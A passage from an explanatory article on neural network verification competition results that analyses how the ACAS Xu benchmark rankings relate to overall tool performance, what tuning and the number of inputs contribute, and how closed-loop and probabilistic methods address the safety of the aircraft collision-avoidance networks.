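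Graphics cards have made the best tools faster without much effect on how many instances they solve. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in less than 3 seconds on the g5 machine in 2026, compared with nnenum's 1 to 78 seconds on m5. The two use different methods, so the card accounts for only part of the difference. PyRAT had solved 185 of the 186 instances without a graphics card the year before, and nnenum had solved all of them, so 116 seconds is enough for a good CPU tool on networks this small.

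The effect of tuning is the hardest to measure. NeuralSAT solved nearly every instance in both years, and its developers report no tuning, so a tool can achieve this without settings chosen for each benchmark. Such settings may matter more for other tools. NNV solved 67 more instances on the same type of machine, so the gain probably came from changes to the program or its settings. Its developers updated their settings for 2026, but they do not report running the new code with the old settings, which would separate the two effects.

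Even a tool without special settings can fit the benchmark too closely if its developers have tested every new idea on the same 186 instances. Vibecheck, a new tool with a perfect result, took only two months to develop. The group behind nnenum had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it. It combines known techniques, including polyhedra, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised linear bounds, with a branch-and-bound search on the graphics card that its developers think may be new. An agent can run a public benchmark any number of times, so the ACAS Xu result alone is weak evidence that Vibecheck works elsewhere. Its second place across the regular track's 24 benchmarks is much stronger evidence.

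Developers had less time to adapt to the ACAS Xu variants introduced in 2026. The monotonic set was easy and tests only the search for violations, since Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties and CORA to 47. The isomorphic set separated the tools that had tied on the original list. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. PyRAT proved 40 of the 46 instances that hold but found none of the four violations, although it had found all 47 on the original benchmark. This gap could come from tuning to the old properties, the greater difficulty of the new ones, or immature support for VNN-LIB 2.0. New properties on the original networks, in the original format, would be a cleaner test of tuning.

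## What the results say about other networks and about aircraft safety

Few readers of an ACAS Xu comparison need to verify ACAS Xu itself. Some want to know whether the best tool on this benchmark will also be the best on their own network. Others care about the aircraft and may take a high solved rate as a sign that the system's advice is safe.

### How well the ACAS Xu ranking predicts the overall ranking

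In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances. Over the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second, followed by PyRAT, CORA and NNV. nnenum came sixth, ahead of only SobolBox. Under the alternative scoring by Kaulen and colleagues, which allowed counterexamples a small tolerance, nnenum came fifth.

The 2026 ranking covers 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score is 2,400.

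| Place | Tool | Overall score | Instances solved, of 3,373 | ACAS Xu solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 186 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 186 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 186 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 183 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 177 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 184 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 179 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 118 |
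| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 92 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 178 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 183 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 157 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 85 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the ACAS Xu scores and the overall scores was 0.87 in 2026. In 2025 it was 0.56 under the main scoring and 0.74 under the alternative, but with only seven tools, one misplaced entry has a large effect.

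The ACAS Xu ranking is somewhat informative, but it mostly separates weak or unfinished tools from the rest. Nine tools solved at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances in 2026, yet their overall scores ranged from 489 to 2,344. SuperSimple solved half as many ACAS Xu instances as nnenum but finished two places above it overall.

### Where nnenum failed and where it did not compete

A tool can have a low overall score because it failed on many benchmarks or because it never entered them. In 2025 nnenum's developers listed 12 benchmarks, ten of them in the regular track. The list did not include the image sets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Perfect scores on those ten regular-track benchmarks would have given nnenum 1,000 points, fewer than the 1,228.4 points PyRAT scored in third place.

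The 2026 tables show how nnenum did on each benchmark, but its code had changed since 2025, so these results don't exactly explain the earlier ranking.

| Benchmark, 2026 | Inputs | nnenum: proved / violated | α,β-CROWN: proved / violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 / 44 | 139 / 47 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 3 / 11 | 20 / 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 |
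| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 45 / 17 | 45 / 17 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 21 / 1 | 25 / 127 |
| Indoor scenes (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 50 / 2 | 93 / 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | no results | 127 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | no results | 139 / 38 |

A missing result can mean either that a tool did not enter a benchmark or that it timed out on every instance, because Ladner and colleagues leave the tool out of the benchmark's table in both cases. nnenum has no results for CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and its developers' list of benchmarks for 2026 omits both, so it probably did not enter them. The list does include Relusplitter and VGGNet16, for which nnenum also has no results, so it may have run on those and solved nothing. But the list is not fully reliable, since it omits two benchmarks on which nnenum did receive results.

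nnenum scored 1,855 points fewer than α,β-CROWN, and 1,144 of those points come from the 12 benchmarks nnenum did not enter. The rest of the gap comes from the 12 benchmarks with results for nnenum, where it scored 489.3 points and α,β-CROWN scored a perfect 1,200.

The type of failure also varied between networks. On CORA's image classifiers, nnenum proved almost as many properties as α,β-CROWN but found only one of 127 violations. SuperSimple found 126 of them with a standard gradient attack, so a better search for counterexamples would have helped nnenum far more there than better proofs. On the lattice networks, nnenum found 11 of the 12 violations but proved only 3 of the 20 true properties.

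### Why the number of inputs matters

Cutting every input's range in half divides a region into 2ᵈ pieces, where d is the number of inputs. That makes 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. A verifier can cut only some of the inputs, but when there are many, each cut narrows the output's range only slightly. Suppose the output is a linear function that depends equally on all the inputs. Halving one input's range then narrows the output's range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% with five inputs and 0.016% with the 3,072 of a small colour photograph.

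Splitting on ReLU units scales better for images than splitting on inputs. If each pixel can change only slightly, many units keep the same state over the whole region, and the verifier has to split only some of the others. Each split lets the verifier treat one unit exactly, however many pixels feed into it. PyRAT accordingly splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU units on larger networks, while CORA can split both at once. A tool can therefore do very well on ACAS Xu without a good rule for choosing which units to split, but it would need one for images.

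Having few inputs also helps nnenum because, in the exact version of its method, each polyhedron needs only one variable per input. Its linear programs therefore have five variables on ACAS Xu and could have thousands on images.

The lattice networks show that a small number of inputs isn't sufficient. A two-level lattice network has two inputs and computes a function of the form

f(x) = maxⱼ minᵢ∈Sⱼ ℓᵢ(x),

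where each ℓᵢ is a linear function and each Sⱼ selects some of them. The benchmark's networks have between 8 and 64 linear functions and as many selector sets. Written as ordinary fully connected networks, they have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. A method that works through the ReLU units one by one has a great many to consider. One that samples or cuts the two-dimensional square of inputs does not depend on the number of units in the same way, and SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, gave the correct answer on all 32 instances. SobolBox also did reasonably well on ACAS Xu, but it solved just 19% of safeNLP, which has 30 inputs.

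The number of inputs is therefore one of several features that determine which tool does well. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built instances with known correct answers, measured several properties that make an instance hard, and found that different verifiers struggle with different aspects of a problem. If so, no single list of networks, however long, can produce a ranking that holds for every user. A user with an image classifier learns more from the CIFAR-100 results than from ACAS Xu, and would learn still more from testing the verifiers on a few dozen of their own properties.

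### What SuperSimple shows about the benchmarks

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a baseline, to show how much a non-expert could verify with simple techniques and modest hardware. It uses an attack, CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN. Its solved rate of 46% suggests that almost half of the regular track is easy.

That figure depends heavily on one benchmark. SafeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, supplied 823 of the 1,551 solved instances. Without it, SuperSimple's solved rate falls from 46% to 32%. If every benchmark counts equally, SuperSimple's average solved rate is 29%.

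The results for individual benchmarks are more useful. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN and one more than Vibecheck. On CORA's image classifiers, it solved 147 instances, while the leaders solved 152. These two sets hardly distinguish good verifiers any more. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple found nearly every known violation but produced no proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 266. Part of this difference comes from how the benchmarks were designed, because the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

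SuperSimple's results probably understate how many instances are easy. It has no results on eight of the benchmarks Kaulen entered it in. One covers the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven tools solved every instance in it. Another is MetaRoom, where nine tools proved at least half of the properties and several proved over 90. Some of these failures may come from unsupported network files or from running out of time on a machine without a graphics card, rather than from hard properties.

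SuperSimple's ninth place also depends on auto_LiRPA, a library that the α,β-CROWN team has developed for years and that SuperSimple uses to compute its bounds. nnenum's developers wrote their own method, so comparing the two programs is partly a comparison between a mature shared library and a small group's code.

### What Vibecheck shows about the effort behind a rank

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second in both tracks. In the regular track it had or tied for the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and it received no penalties. The same group's nnenum came eleventh. The two tools also differ in method and hardware, so the gap between them does not measure Claude Code's contribution alone.

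Vibecheck shows that a strong verifier no longer requires years of programming. It still relied on earlier research, because most of the methods it combines came from previous papers, including those of the α,β-CROWN team. Building it took two months of calendar time, but Ladner and colleagues don't report the hours of human supervision or the cost of the model. Bak describes the process in a blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (2026).

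Results on new benchmarks offer some evidence that Vibecheck is not just fitted to old problems. It solved 49 of 50 instances in a new set on adaptive cruise control and all 50 in another, Smart Turn. But proposers submitted benchmarks between April and June, and teams submitted tools in mid-July, so developers had time to test on the new problems too.

Only 65.4 points separated Vibecheck from α,β-CROWN. More than half of that gap, 38.9 points, comes from a set of 45 traffic-sign instances on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. These networks use a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradients are of little use in searching for counterexamples. No verifier proved any property in the set. An engineer who needs proofs about ordinary ReLU networks could reasonably ignore this part of the gap.

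α,β-CROWN's lead does not come from the seven benchmarks that its own team proposed or co-proposed. Without them, its score would be 1,700.1 and Vibecheck's 1,632.5, a slightly larger gap. On those seven, Vibecheck actually scored 2.2 points more in total. α,β-CROWN lost its points there partly to ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs, and partly to its one penalty of the year, on its team's own test for wrong answers. ACT's proofs deserve some caution because no other tool came close to that number and no tool found a counterexample that could expose an error. Removing them leaves the order of all thirteen tools unchanged.

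### A solved property may be a property that fails

A property counts as solved whether the tool proves it or finds a violation. A tool that solves 100% of the ACAS Xu properties has therefore shown that 75% of them hold (139 of 186). A tool that solves 100% of the properties on the monotonic variant has shown that none of them hold.

Even the 139 proofs cover only a small part of what the networks do. Property 3, about an intruder straight ahead, restricts all five inputs. Multiplying the shares of the ranges that it allows gives

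(300/60,760) × (0.12/2π) × (0.0416/2π) × (220/1,100) × (240/1,200) ≈ 1/40,000,000.

Property 1 allows any angles but requires an intruder at least 55,948 feet away and a large difference in speed. Its region makes up about 0.02% of the input space. Volume is a poor measure of importance, because most of the space is harmless encounters and the properties' designers picked situations that matter. But a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give dangerous advice almost everywhere else.

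Each property also covers only one decision. In property 3, the aircraft are less than a second from passing each other, and a strong turn would move one of them sideways by at most about 22 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision is usually defined by a horizontal distance of under 500 feet. Whether the aircraft survives depends almost entirely on the advice it received earlier, which property 3 does not cover.

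### From single decisions to whole flights

A *closed-loop* analysis includes the effect of each decision on the next. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the new positions change the network's inputs. Each advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks is used next. With five possible advisories at each step, ten steps allow almost 10 million sequences, although most never occur.

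Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid following all these sequences forwards by working backwards from collisions. Their method, quantized state backreachability, works roughly as follows:

1. It divides the possible positions and headings into small cells and rounds the networks' inputs, so that every state in a cell receives the same advisory. One run of a network is then enough for each cell.
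2. It starts with the cells in which the aircraft collide.
3. It computes which cells could lead there in one step, and keeps those for which the network really gives the advisory in question.
4. It repeats the third step. If no earlier cells remain, the rounded system cannot reach a collision from a valid starting state.
5. If a path leads back to a valid starting state, it simulates the encounter with the original networks. When the collision disappears without the rounding, it tries again with smaller cells.

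The analysis found encounters in which the original networks also lead to a collision. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory at once and turn ideally, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favour the system, so sensor noise or a slow response cannot explain the failures. By then, four verifiers had solved 185 of the 186 benchmark instances in the 2021 competition. That progress showed how well the verifiers work but did not establish whether the networks prevent collisions.

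Proofs about single decisions can still help show that whole flights are safe. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used Reluplex and another verifier, ReluVal, to determine which advisories a network can give in each small region. They then computed every way an encounter could develop. Under stated limits on how the aircraft move, they proved safety for some networks inspired by the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. The networks they studied were not the 45 benchmark networks, so their result does not conflict with Bak and Tran's.

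The benchmark cersyve takes a different route to a guarantee over time. Its proposers point out that ACAS Xu covers only part of the state space, whereas their properties have to hold everywhere in a bounded one. Each instance includes a network h that marks a state x as acceptable if, say, h(x) ≤ 0. The verifier must prove two statements:

- every acceptable state obeys the safety constraint;
- from every acceptable state, the controller leads to another acceptable state.

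If both statements hold, a system that starts in an acceptable state stays safe at every later step, by induction. The method combines the system's motion and the controller in one network, so an ordinary verifier can check both statements. The control problems have only two to six state variables, and half of the 12 instances were violated. A certificate for the ACAS Xu networks would have to cover all 45 networks and the switching between them. It would also have to exclude the starting states from which Bak and Tran showed that the aircraft collide.

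### How much of a region breaks a property

A property counts as violated whether one input in a million breaks it or all of them do. The *violation rate* is the share of a region's inputs that break the property or, more generally, the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution breaks it. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compute guaranteed bounds on such probabilities, whereas sampling gives only confidence intervals.

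Their algorithm cuts the input region into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output for each. Some boxes turn out to be entirely safe and some entirely unsafe, and it keeps cutting the rest. At any time,

P(boxes shown to be unsafe) ≤ violation rate ≤ 1 − P(boxes shown to be safe).

The modified toy network from the first section, with its small unsafe corner at (2, 2), shows how the bounds on the violation rate tighten. When the square is cut into quarters, three of them can be proved safe, so the rate is at most 25%. Cutting the remaining quarter in the same way lowers the limit to 6.25%, and after eight rounds it is 1 in 65,536. After ten rounds, the box in the corner is small enough to be entirely unsafe, so the rate is at least about 1 in a million. The true value is about 1 in 400,000. An ordinary verifier would have stopped at the first counterexample.

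Counting unsafe inputs is harder in theory than finding one. With uniformly distributed inputs, the problem is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP problem. The small number of input dimensions helps again, because the algorithm has to cut the input space into boxes and calculate each one's probability. On an earlier ACAS Xu case study of probabilistic robustness, Boetius and his co-authors' program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, the tool from the original study. One of the program's rules for choosing cuts combines the rule used by BaBSB, from the 2018 comparison, with cuts along the longest edge, which ensure that it eventually cuts every input dimension.

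How well a violation rate reflects real risk depends on the input distribution used to compute it. A uniform distribution over property 1's region makes every angle and speed equally likely, but in real traffic some are more common than others. A low rate can also be misleading in a closed loop, since one advisory can steer the aircraft towards the rare inputs on which the next advisory is wrong. To estimate the risk per flight, engineers would need a realistic model of encounters and would have to follow each encounter to its end.

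### From the research networks to an aircraft

The networks in the benchmark are a compressed version of an early prototype's lookup table and give only horizontal advice. A result about them does not automatically apply to the table, a later version of it, or a retrained network. On the counterexample to property 8, a network and the table give different advice, which shows that compressing the table can change the advice.

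An aircraft would also need other software to estimate the intruder's position from sensor data, convert the units, choose one of the 45 networks, and pick the advisory with the lowest score. If that software picked the highest score by mistake, the advice would be wrong even though all 139 proofs would still be valid. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* argues that the software that implements a network must be proven correct before deployment in safety-critical systems. Such a proof has to cover the rounding and the low-level code that a VNN-COMP instance leaves out.
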